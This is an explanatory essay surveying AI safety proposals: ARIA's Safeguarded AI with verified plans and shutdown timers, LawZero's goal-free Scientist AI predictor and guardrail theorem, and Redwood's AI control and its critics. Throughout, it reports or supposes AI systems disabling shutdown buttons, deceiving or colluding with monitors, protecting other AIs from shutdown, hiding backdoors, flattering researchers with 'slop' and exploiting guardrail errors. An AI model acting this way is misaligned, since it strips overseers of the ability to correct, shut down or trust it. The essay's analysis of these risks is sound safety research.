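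That penalty could lead the system to interfere with human decisions. If the model contains a definite forecast that a town council will meet on Tuesday, the system can reduce its penalty by making sure the council meets then. Dalrymple therefore wants the model to leave human decisions largely open, so that the best way to limit the penalty is to leave people alone. The list doesn't include a way to measure departures from the status quo. One reader objected that any plan for clean water will have countless side effects on people's lives, and asked how the system could tell these from manipulation.

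### A timer in place of a button

The agent in the earlier shutdown example disabled its button because the operators might otherwise have stopped it before it finished. Now suppose that, instead of a button, there is a timer that always stops the system after 30 days unless the system disables it. The system can finish its task in that time, and nothing that happens later affects its score. Disabling the timer lowers the score by 0.01, as disabling the button did. The system therefore leaves the timer alone, because doing so gives a score of 1 instead of 0.99.

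The button gave the agent a reason to influence its operators, since their decision affected its score. With a timer, the operators make no such decision during the run, so the agent has no reason to persuade them or hide anything from them. The designers also don't have to find a reward for being off that is neither too high nor too low. If people do nothing when the timer runs out, the system stays off. In one arrangement that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, it must pass verification again before another run.

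All this depends on the cut-off in the score, as it did for BoMAI. If the task takes 31 days and finishing it still scores 1, the system gets 0 for leaving the timer alone and 0.99 for disabling it.

The timer also depends on the specification of catastrophe. Dalrymple says it lets people change course periodically only if the specification ensures that most of them remain "physically and mentally intact". A plan could supply apparently clean water for 30 days that contains a slow poison and kills people on day 40. It could also build a second system without a timer, or mislead people so badly that they would approve any renewal. The timer would work as intended in all three cases, so only the specification could rule them out. The world model therefore has to predict the consequences for as long as they matter, even if the system runs only briefly.

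The timer also doesn't help if people notice a disaster on day 3. The monitor and backup are there partly for this reason, but a monitor that can end the run early is a kind of off button, and a system scored on finishing its task could gain by deceiving the monitor. The designers would have to prove that the controller, monitor and backup are safe together. Switching the controller off isn't always enough, either. A self-driving car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe stop, and a town that depends on an AI for its water needs another way to run the pumps on day 31.

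### Modelling people and specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model of human behaviour can list the things a person might do, and the plan must then be safe whichever they choose. A model for a self-driving car might allow a pedestrian to wait, walk or run into the road, without giving any of these a probability. This avoids having to predict people accurately, which would take a model that was practically a human-level AI and that nobody could read.

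Fewer plans pass when the model allows for more of the ways people might behave. If a pedestrian could jump in front of the car at any moment, no moving car can be proved safe. The problem is worse for plans that affect a whole society, because somebody could always respond to a new waterworks by poisoning it. A specification can avoid this problem by limiting only the harm that the plan adds compared with doing nothing, but working out the added harm requires assumptions about how people will respond.

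Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn from data. It is feasible to prove that a DNA synthesiser can't produce anything on a list of known pathogens, and they recommend this as an early project, but proving that it can't produce anything harmful would require a model of how every possible sequence affects the body.

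Their more general reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must have an accurate model of the world, so if AI can be dangerous, world models good enough for a proof are possible. But an attacker needs to understand only the part of the world their plan depends on, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way a plan could do harm. The AI's knowledge may also be in a neural network that nobody can audit.

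Harm is hard to specify even with a perfect world model. A reader of Dalrymple's list imagined AI propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane. To recognise this as a catastrophe, the specification would have to distinguish being persuaded from being misled, which the reader thought might require a complete account of human values. Dalrymple answered that the sealed AI submits a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification, and never argues with anyone about values. If its world model leaves human behaviour unspecified, the AI also can't learn from that model which messages would influence people. He accepted that someone could deliberately put a detailed model of human psychology back in, but treated this as misuse for governments to prevent.

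The answer deals fairly well with an AI that manipulates its supervisors. It is less effective against a plan that changes people's beliefs as a side effect, since the verifier can reject such a plan only if the specification or the penalty covers the change. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what to aim at, so theirs is not the only one with this difficulty. That is true, but a certificate covers only the harms that someone has defined, while a quantilizer's limit on harm holds without any definition of harm.

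### Whether the proofs can grow

Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. A model of a city's water supply would be far larger, and much of it would be uncertain. Another reader of Dalrymple's list doubted that the checking was feasible even in principle, because the verifier would have to simplify the model drastically and lose precision.

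Dalrymple agreed that greater precision takes more computing time and that existing methods won't scale well. But he argued that a simplified model can still give a valid upper limit on risk, even if that limit is too high to be useful. Suppose a plan's real risk is one in 10 million, people will accept one in 1,000, and the verifier can prove only that the risk is below 5%. The plan would then stay in containment, even though its real risk is acceptable. Dalrymple said the result of such a failure is a useless system rather than a runaway one.

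Withholding a plan that can't be proved safe prevents harm only if nobody else releases the same kind of plan without a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to spread the cost of safety across many systems, because good specifications and verification methods, once developed, should make each new system cheaper to check. This would lower the cost of proofs that can be found, but it wouldn't help with useful plans that nobody can prove safe. Dalrymple therefore also calls for worldwide limits on the computing power used for AI, with monitoring to enforce them.

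AI is making proofs much easier to find. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications on which ordinary language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. The models were given the specifications, so the benchmark supports Dalrymple's hopes for the verifier but doesn't test whether anyone can formally specify a catastrophe.

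### ARIA's change of direction

The first version of Safeguarded AI, published in early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper* that checks its outputs. ARIA funded 22 theory projects to produce a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. Nine more teams joined in April 2025 to work on guarantees for particular applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

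ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, but it cancelled this part of the programme in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the money to the software tools for writing and checking proofs.

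The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot while developers might still have kept the riskiest models from the public. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had proved that hypothesis wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with computer security.

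ARIA is funding eight security projects with £22 million, whose targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Under the call for proposals, teams build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends another week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. In 2025, Dalrymple hoped for a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet.

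ARIA has not yet reported a finished verified system of its own. Its work so far is mostly groundwork, such as mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains by a team that interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. The strongest results it cites come from other organisations. Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA built verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. The newest example in Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) comes from the Lean FRO, which develops a language for writing proofs. It used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib and prove that compressing any file and then decompressing it returns the original.

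The zlib proof covers every possible file, which testing could not do. But a program that left every file unchanged would also meet the specification, though it would compress nothing. This gap is harmless because anyone can see whether the files get smaller. A similar gap in a specification of catastrophe might go unnoticed until a harmful plan got through.

Proofs are better suited to security software than to society as a whole, because a network attack consists of bits arriving at a machine, and designers can in principle describe everything the machine may do in response. However, ARIA cites estimates that such attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and that the rest comes from methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers.

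A verified firewall is equally trustworthy whether or not an aligned AI wrote it, so the new programme needs neither value specification nor corrigibility for the firewall itself. The programme no longer aims to certify what the AI does elsewhere. Ammann's open questions for the programme include how well alignment methods will work as AI improves, and whether to assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

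## Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, doubts that companies can keep patching systems that have acquired goals nobody chose. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system with no goals, and he founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero to build it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he cited evidence that leading models deceive, cheat, hack and act to preserve themselves.

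He blames two stages of training. A language model first learns to imitate text written by people, who have goals, and then learns to give answers that people reward. In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He doesn't see how this would earn a model any reward. But people protect others like themselves, so he suspects the models learned the behavior by imitation.

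### Three pillars of agency

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, divide agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree:

1. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A kitchen scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
2. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to them.
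3. *Intelligence* is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it.

Scientist AI would remain intelligent but have as little goal-directedness as possible. It would also have few affordances, since its core only outputs probabilities. Limiting affordances would not be enough on its own, because the oracle in the bank example did its damage with one word, so the proposal depends mainly on removing goals.

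Fornasiere and colleagues give an example of how training creates a preference. A classifier trained only to fit its data doesn't favour any class, but a classifier trained with double weight on one class favours that class. Suppose an email has a 40% chance of being spam. An ordinary classifier gets its best average score by reporting 40%. If the designers count spam twice, the classifier does best by reporting 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%.

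### Separating a claim from the fact that someone made it

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical design and LawZero's safety case. The predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. It is trained to match the *Bayesian posterior*, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world, giving more weight to simpler ones, and updating on a fixed set of data. Nobody can compute this exactly, so a neural network approximates it.

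Before training, LawZero would sort every record into one of two kinds. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else is a *communication act*, which records only that a certain source said something at a certain time. If people write on a web page that the Earth is flat, the network would be trained on the true statement that they wrote it. Adding a million more such pages would teach the network more about the people who wrote them, but would not teach it that the Earth is flat.

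A second component, the *explainer*, proposes possible explanations for each record. When the record is a claim, one of the explanations must be that the claim is true. The predictor then estimates how probable each explanation is.

Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working. Its maker would praise it in a brochure 95% of the time if it worked and 90% of the time if it didn't, so reading the brochure's praise raises the chance only to 21%. An independent trial would report success 80% of the time if the drug worked and 5% of the time if it didn't, so a successful trial alone would raise the chance from 20% to 80%. Users can then ask whether the drug works, instead of what a person would say about it.

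This assumes that "the drug works" has the same meaning in the network as it does for users. The network might instead learn the meaning "well-informed people would agree that the drug works", which fits almost all the same records. Bengio and colleagues argue that real facts explain the records more simply. One fact about a compound can account for measurements, papers in several languages and a competitor's failed product, whereas a theory about people's opinions needs a separate explanation for each. They list this as an assumption and suggest testing whether the predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They also specify what the sorting of records must achieve, but give no algorithm for it.

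A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what it has learned internally. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that people could trust such a predictor when it expressed high confidence, although it might not report everything it had learned. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues accept that the network may encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

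### What "honest" and "disinterested" mean

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *honest* if its answers depend only on its starting assumptions, its data and the kinds of explanation it can consider, and not on the effects the answers will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong. One trained on everything chemists knew in 1930 would probably have predicted that CFCs were safe refrigerants, because nobody discovered their threat to the ozone layer until the 1970s.

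A *disinterested* predictor has no stake in the outcomes its answers bring about. To build one, developers must not reward, penalise, rank or select predictors based on the consequences of using their answers, whether real, predicted or desired. The predictor may still forecast consequences. Unlike the oracle that earned a point when the bank failed, it would learn only from data that existed before it answered. Developers could include a later record of the bank's failure in a new training run, but only as one more fact for the predictor to explain.

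The formal definition uses relabelled futures. Take any relabelling σ that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A predictor Q is *consequence-invariant* if relabelling a question never changes the answer:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where y is the statement and x is the context. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal posterior has this property, and they require the training process to treat relabelled futures alike as well.

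In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a line, with odds that depend partly on the published forecast. To steer the marker to +10 from anywhere, the predictor would have to push it right from both −5 and +5. But the situation has mirror symmetry around 0, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes right at +5 must push left equally hard at −5, and therefore can't steer the marker to +10. It could still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be put into words, which Bengio and colleagues leave for later work. People keeping control of AI and people losing it are not obviously mirror images, so it is unclear how much the property rules out when those are the outcomes.

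Self-fulfilling forecasts need separate treatment. In the bank example, publishing a 3% chance of failure leads to a 3% chance, and publishing 100% leads to certain failure, so either forecast would be correct once people read it. LawZero would have the predictor estimate what would happen after each possible answer. Ordinary code around the predictor, called the *scaffold*, would then choose an answer by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting these estimates right as an open problem.

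### What the safety theorem proves

LawZero's main theorem is about the risk that a predictor could be dangerous partway through training, even if it would reach the right answers in the end. Designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and limit how much using the predictor may raise the odds of that event compared with having it never answer. A predictor is dangerous if it exceeds this limit even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. The odds are calculated from the ideal posterior, so harms that nobody could have foreseen from the data don't count.

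The theorem states that

probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

All the networks that training could start from can be sorted into groups with about the same error. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply any group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, training would produce a dangerous predictor at most one time in a million. With the same R but a C of one billion, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

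The proof takes only a few lines, because Bengio and colleagues assume that a finite C exists. The main work is in their reasons for thinking that both numbers are small, which rest on four conditions:

1. The ideal posterior, and nothing else, gives the lowest possible training error.
2. Training contains no signal about the consequences of using the predictor's answers.
3. Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the answers.
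4. The harm is so difficult to bring about that it takes many coordinated errors.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the fourth condition with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Gradually harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages per user, for a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative.

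The errors need not be independent, because one short rule can produce them all. A predictor might answer honestly except in conversations of a certain kind, where it always reports a low risk. The 20-bit clause that Bengio and Michael Cohen described for imitators in 2024 was a rule of this kind. If the probability that an untrained network follows such a rule is about 2^−20, R would be closer to one in a million than to 10^−20,000. That could still be an acceptable risk for a training run, but training could increase it by much less before it became unacceptable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of how rare harmful errors are can fail badly if those errors line up with common patterns in the network.

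Nobody has measured C or R, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors at each level of error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Readers who reject the fourth condition can use a simpler result in the paper's appendix, which shows that the guarded predictor becomes as safe as the ideal posterior with unlimited training, but guarantees nothing for the limited training a real developer can do.

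### The predictor as a guardrail

LawZero plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail that checks another AI system's actions. When an agent proposes to run a program or send a message, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm. If the estimate is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. Bengio thinks current monitors either are too simple to catch a clever agent or are language models that people can't fully trust. A predictor without goals would have no reason to understate the risk to help the agent.

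A low threshold can still allow a lot of harm. Suppose the guardrail permits any action with a risk below 1 in 10,000, and the agent takes a million permitted actions. If each is just under the threshold, the expected number of harms is almost 100 (1,000,000 × 0.0001), even if every estimate is correct. To keep the expected number below 1, the threshold would have to be one in a million. The guardrail would then block many more useful actions, and people would need millions of observed cases to check whether its estimates were right.

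The safety case uses a relative threshold, which limits how much an action may raise the log-odds of harm. The odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, and a limit of 0.1 lets them grow by about 10.5%. An action that raises a 1% risk to 1.1% would pass, although it adds about one harm per 1,000 cases. Doubling a risk of one in a million adds only one harm per million cases, yet the guardrail would block it unless the designers had set it to ignore such small probabilities.

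Bengio and colleagues recognise that many individually acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable risk. They suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget and dividing it among the actions, but leave the details to future work. For now, they have to assume that a perfect predictor with this guardrail would stay within the overall limit. They also assume that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which would not be true of a system controlling a hospital's ventilators.

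### Who defines harm

People have to decide which harms the predictor looks for and how much risk to accept. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should set the risk threshold, depending on the kind of harm. In the paper, the designers choose the harms. The predictor can't make that choice for them, because many moral statements appear in its data only as things people have said, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that it will converge on moral truth.

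But the definition can be in ordinary language. Bengio considers this a major advantage over the kind of safety proofs Dalrymple proposed, because he thinks nobody can write a formula for harm to people and societies. With an honest predictor, ambiguity in the definition would also lead to caution. Suppose a plan will certainly make thousands of people dependent on a chatbot, and there is a 20% chance that "serious psychological harm" includes such dependence. The predictor reports a risk of at least 20%, and the guardrail blocks the plan.

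This is easier than stating everything people value, because designers need only describe some outcomes to avoid. It also doesn't require the predictor to care about them. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They say theirs doesn't have to be that robust, because training never optimises the predictor against it. However, an untrusted agent does optimise against it when searching for plans that will pass the guardrail. The definition is then a proxy again, and the agent gains from any harmful plan the definition doesn't cover.

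### Turning the predictor into an agent

A predictor that only answers questions faces the commercial pressure that Gwern described, because buyers want systems that act. Bengio used to stress that Scientist AI was not an agent. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he claimed that he could turn the predictor into a capable agent with the same kind of guarantees. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose what to do based on those estimates.

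Honest predictions can still lead to unsafe actions. In the earlier shutdown example, an agent had a 90% chance of finishing its task if it left its shutdown button alone and was certain to finish if it disabled the button. An honest predictor would report both probabilities, and a scaffold that picks the action with the best chance of success would disable the button unless the safety goal forbids it. The harmful events in LawZero's paper include any action that meaningfully reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system, which would cover disabling the button. Corrigibility then becomes part of the definition of harm. This may be easier than training an agent to accept shutdown, because the predictor has no reason to hide that a plan disables the button, but the definition must also cover subtler ways of influencing the operators.

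The risk also depends on how the scaffold uses the probabilities. Suppose people would disable the button 1% of the time. Instead of picking the best action, the scaffold could pick at random from the actions that people would take in the cases where they succeed. The chance of disabling the button is then

(0.01 × 1)/(0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 1.1%.

This is almost as cautious as a quantilizer, but the method offers little protection on a much harder task. If ordinary plans succeed one time in a million, and a dangerous plan that people would try one time in 10,000 always succeeds, it picks the dangerous plan 99% of the time.

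Errors in the predictor would still be dangerous even with a good definition of harm. Suppose a harmful plan has to pass three safety checks, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving it. A harmful plan picked at random gets through one time in a million. But an agent that searches a million harmful plans has a 63% chance of finding one that gets through. If harmful plans are also the most effective, the agent will choose it.

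LawZero's safety case relies on coordinated errors being rare because nothing in training coordinates them. However, a later search for the best plan can have the same effect as coordination by finding cases where unrelated errors happen to line up, even if the predictor has no hidden goal. The theorem does not cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes, but these become a main source of danger once an agent starts searching for plans.

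Bengio knows about this problem, and told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail facing a fully adversarial agent is "hopeless" because no neural network is perfect. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as parts of the same network that answer different questions. The predictor would also estimate how reliable its answers were, and training would keep the agent from exploiting areas where the guardrail's answers were uncertain. This should help with wrong answers that the predictor rates as unreliable, but confident errors would remain and a search would find them.

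He says the guarantee doesn't formally depend on these reliability estimates, because training penalises any departure from the ideal predictor. The published accuracy argument assumes that the real predictor comes close to the ideal one on nearly all the questions it is given in use. This assumption is much harder to satisfy when an agent chooses the questions and gains from choosing ones the predictor gets wrong.

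Joint training also seems to conflict with the requirement that no training signal rank predictors by the predicted consequences of their answers, because it teaches part of the network to prefer actions with good predicted results. LawZero might avoid this by treating the choice of action as another probability to estimate, as in the 1.1% example, but it would need to prove that the guardrail's answers stay disinterested when both parts share a network. Developers could also break the rule unintentionally if they try two versions with customers and keep the one that completes more tasks, since this selects a predictor by the consequences of its answers.

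The safety case that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 explicitly leaves out the safety of agents built on the predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research. Bengio's claim therefore describes a research goal that he has reasons to think is achievable. Until LawZero publishes the agent's training objective and a proof that accounts for searching, the predictor's guarantee shouldn't be assumed to cover the agent.

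Someone could also deliberately build an unsafe version by writing a short program that repeatedly asks the predictor for the best next action and carries it out without any guardrail. Bengio accepts that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could do this, and he calls for international agreements as well as technical safety. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and let the public ask only factual questions that aren't about the behaviour of agents. The public couldn't ask, for example, what an expert chemist would do to make a drug.

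### Experiments, cost and time

A predictor that never acts may also learn less about the world. If people who take a vitamin are healthier, the data may not show whether the vitamin helps them or healthier people are more likely to take it. An experiment could show which is true. Bengio replies that the predictor can learn from experiments that people and other AI systems have already done. It could choose new experiments by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and the guardrail would reject harmful ones. For two equally likely theories, an experiment gives one bit of information if they predict opposite results, but only about 0.03 bits if one gives a result a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%.

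This separates understanding from the desire to understand, but a system that keeps choosing experiments is again an agent. Bengio and colleagues' safety case doesn't cover such a system, and they warn that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to remove.

The evidence for Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical, and the safety case reports no experiments. The experiment on LawZero's research page is relevant to the risk that a model behaves differently after training, but it doesn't test the design. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Some developers use one of these disturbances during training, so a model might learn to tell when it is being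 trained.

Bengio plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, and to continue training existing models with LawZero's objective and data. The second approach is cheaper, but the guarantees don't apply to it, because they require a randomly initialised network. He hopes to show that the models become more honest without becoming less capable. He even expects Scientist AI to reason better than current models, because it has to break an argument into statements and estimate the probability of each, but nobody has tested this yet.

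Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports critics' concerns that the approach may be less solid in practice and may arrive too late. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for current models, since the network, methods and raw data would be similar. Using a full-sized predictor as a guardrail would still roughly double the computing cost, because a developer would have to train both the predictor and the agent. A smaller guardrail would be cheaper, and Bengio thinks it could work because predicting harm is a narrower task. But he says an agent might find loopholes in a guardrail less intelligent than itself, so the guardrail would have to improve as agents did.

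At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. Bengio said this was enough for a proof of concept, but that companies, governments or larger donors would have to pay for a competitive agent. He wants the plan to produce something useful no matter when time runs out, starting with a rough guardrail that doesn't meet all the conditions of the theorem. Companies could add it to their existing monitors while LawZero worked on the agent. He also warns that it would be very dangerous for companies to use untrustworthy AI to design its successors, because the AI could hide backdoors in code too complicated for people to check.

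## Supervising a system that is assumed untrustworthy

LawZero wants a guardrail that people can trust because it has no goals. Until someone builds one, companies will go on using systems they can't fully trust, and *AI control* is a way to use them more safely. Developers assume that a system may have bad aims and try to defeat their safety measures. They arrange its permissions and supervision so that it couldn't do serious harm even then.

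The best-known argument for supervising AI systems as if they were untrustworthy is Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. They are concerned with *scheming*, in which an AI system chooses its actions to improve its chances of eventually seizing power. The first line of defence is alignment, which means making sure the system isn't scheming, and the second is control, which means keeping people safe even if it is. A scheming system can then cause a catastrophe only if both fail. Greenblatt and Shlegeris compare this to company security. No large company can be sure that all its employees are loyal, so a careful one makes sure that a few disloyal employees couldn't do much damage.

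### Changing the options instead of the aims

The approach in Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* amounts to holding a system's motives fixed and changing what it can do. The agent in the earlier shutdown example got 0.90 by leaving its button alone and 0.99 by disabling it. Suppose its operators protect the button so that an attempt to disable it succeeds only half the time, and switch the agent off whenever an attempt fails. Trying is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.01 = 0.49, so the agent leaves the button alone. It has the same goal as before and is no more willing to accept correction.

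A more ambitious agent might still try. If success were worth 100 to it, even a 1% chance would be worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.01 = 0.99, which is more than 0.90. Because deterrence depends on what the system wants, Redwood Research asks for safety measures that the system cannot defeat. Carlsmith adds that people could make cooperation more rewarding, but this also depends on what the system wants.

Control therefore needs neither correct values nor corrigibility. People still have to specify which outcomes are unacceptable, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's servers, but this is much easier than specifying what they value. A company can also apply control to models it already has, whereas Scientist AI requires training a different kind of model from scratch. This keeps the safety tax fairly low, at least while supervision takes few resources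 compared with the work the system does.

### What the supervisors have to do

Supervisors must be able to recognise harm, check enough of the system's work, and respond in time. Carlsmith considers recognising harm the central difficulty. An advanced system might pursue a strategy that people could not have thought of and would not recognise as dangerous while it was in progress. Adding more staff would not help if none of them could see the problem.

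Meeting the other two requirements depends partly on money. If people review one action in ten, chosen at random, they have a 90% chance of missing any particular harmful action. Reviewing every action takes longer, so a correct judgement may come too late to prevent the damage. AI supervisors are faster and cheaper than people, so Carlsmith expects that enough computing power would do much to meet both requirements.

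If AI models supervise the system, people have to trust those models. A weak model may be trustworthy because it can't scheme, but it may also miss what a stronger system is doing. Another copy of the strong system would understand more, but might collude with it. Carlsmith thinks relying on untrusted AI to supervise a superintelligence would be "extremely dicey", because preventing the two from colluding is as hard as the original problem.

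*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which is also making tests before release less reliable.

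### Whether anyone acts on a warning

Supervision also achieves little if operators ignore what it finds. Redwood Research counts it as a success when a company catches its AI trying to cause harm, even though the AI is still misaligned. Redwood argues that everyone would then know there was a serious problem, and that the company would be far more likely to shut the system down until it had a credible solution.

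Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, doubts this. He expects a company in that position to announce that its safety systems worked as designed and to keep the alarming details to itself. He thinks that without control, society would usually have stopped the same AI later, after a moderately large accident visible outside the company. He points out that aviation safety improved largely because fatal accidents forced governments to act. He compares control to a dam that holds back the floods expected every ten years but not the larger ones expected every 50 years. People feel safe, build houses beside the river, and lose more when the larger flood comes.

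One critic replied that the worst things an AI could do inside a company, such as sabotaging safety research, might never become visible outside, in which case they would be caught internally or not at all. The critic also didn't expect public accidents until AI had a plausible chance of taking over, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an attack that Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* summarises. This supports Kulveit's expectation that there will be smaller public incidents first, though it doesn't show that letting them happen is a good policy. Another reader objected that it would be wrong to let people suffer a moderate catastrophe because of a guess about how they would react to being protected.

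A company could address the part of Kulveit's objection that concerns secrecy by disclosing the attempts it catches. Outsiders could then learn from a failed attempt without suffering a successful one. They might still take it less seriously than an accident, and disclosure doesn't guarantee that the company will stop. Casper and Mindermann note that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and call for stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them.

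### A limited range, and what to do with it

Redwood Research says that its approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". Control depends on people and weaker, trusted AI systems being able to keep up with the system they supervise. Once the gap is too large, adequate supervision takes too many resources, and eventually nobody can tell whether the supervision is adequate. People then need another method, most obviously alignment.

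Greenblatt and Shlegeris are interested in a range of AI capability that starts with the first systems able to substantially reduce the risk from later ones, for example by greatly speeding up safety research. They believe developers could control such systems without a fundamental breakthrough. In early 2024, they judged control a much more tractable way than alignment to reduce the risk from scheming over the following eight years. Carlsmith likewise hopes for systems that can make humanity much more competent but can't disempower it, given people's countermeasures. He warns that a system's abilities may be uneven, so a model that is ordinary at most tasks could be good enough at one to find a plan its supervisors wouldn't recognise.

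This is the same bet that Christiano made against Yudkowsky, that AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Control can improve the odds by raising the capability at which systems become too dangerous, but it can't guarantee that they will be useful before they reach that point. In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one advocate says the goal is to reach trustworthy AI systems that can replace everyone working on safety but are not superintelligent. Those systems would then take over the safety work. People would still have to make them trustworthy first, which means solving alignment for systems at about that level of capability.

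### The danger from later systems

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) argues that control addresses a small part of the risk. He divides the future into a stage with AI of roughly human ability that can transform research and a later stage with superintelligence. He considers 2–20% a reasonable estimate of the chance of successful scheming in the first stage, but he expects most of the danger to come in the second. He thinks the first systems will matter mainly for whether they help solve the problems of aligning their successors.

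In Wentworth's typical disaster, a company asks its AI, which isn't scheming, how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The researchers can't test it without building the superintelligence. They have little understanding of the problem, and the AI may flatter them by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. If they ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, they may get a convincing defence, because such a defence is easier to find than a real solution. Even if someone correctly verifies that the AI isn't scheming, the company still builds the superintelligence with a method that doesn't work.

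Shlegeris answered that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". He thinks stopping early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research is clearly valuable, and that the work deserves perhaps 20% of all effort on AI safety. He counts getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of control, but treats getting it out of honest but mistaken systems as a separate problem. He therefore accepts much of Wentworth's description of control but rejects his estimate of its importance. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found the point on which they disagreed, which was how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but had not yet debated it.

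A commenter used invented numbers to compare the value of control and alignment research. In the example, the first stage has a 10% risk of disaster and the second has a 99% risk, so the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%. Halving the first risk through control raises this to 0.95%, while reducing the second to 98% through alignment research raises it to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both improvements were worth billions of dollars, although alignment research adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival.

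The calculation treats the two risks as separate, but the main reason for control is that controlled AI systems could do research that reduces the second risk. If that research reduced the second risk from 99% to 90%, and the first risk were halved to 5%, the chance of survival would be 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%. If the research were slop, the second risk would stay at 99%, or rise because people had become overconfident. The case for control therefore depends heavily on whether people can recognise good alignment research from an AI. Successes in fields where answers are easy to check would be weak evidence that they can.

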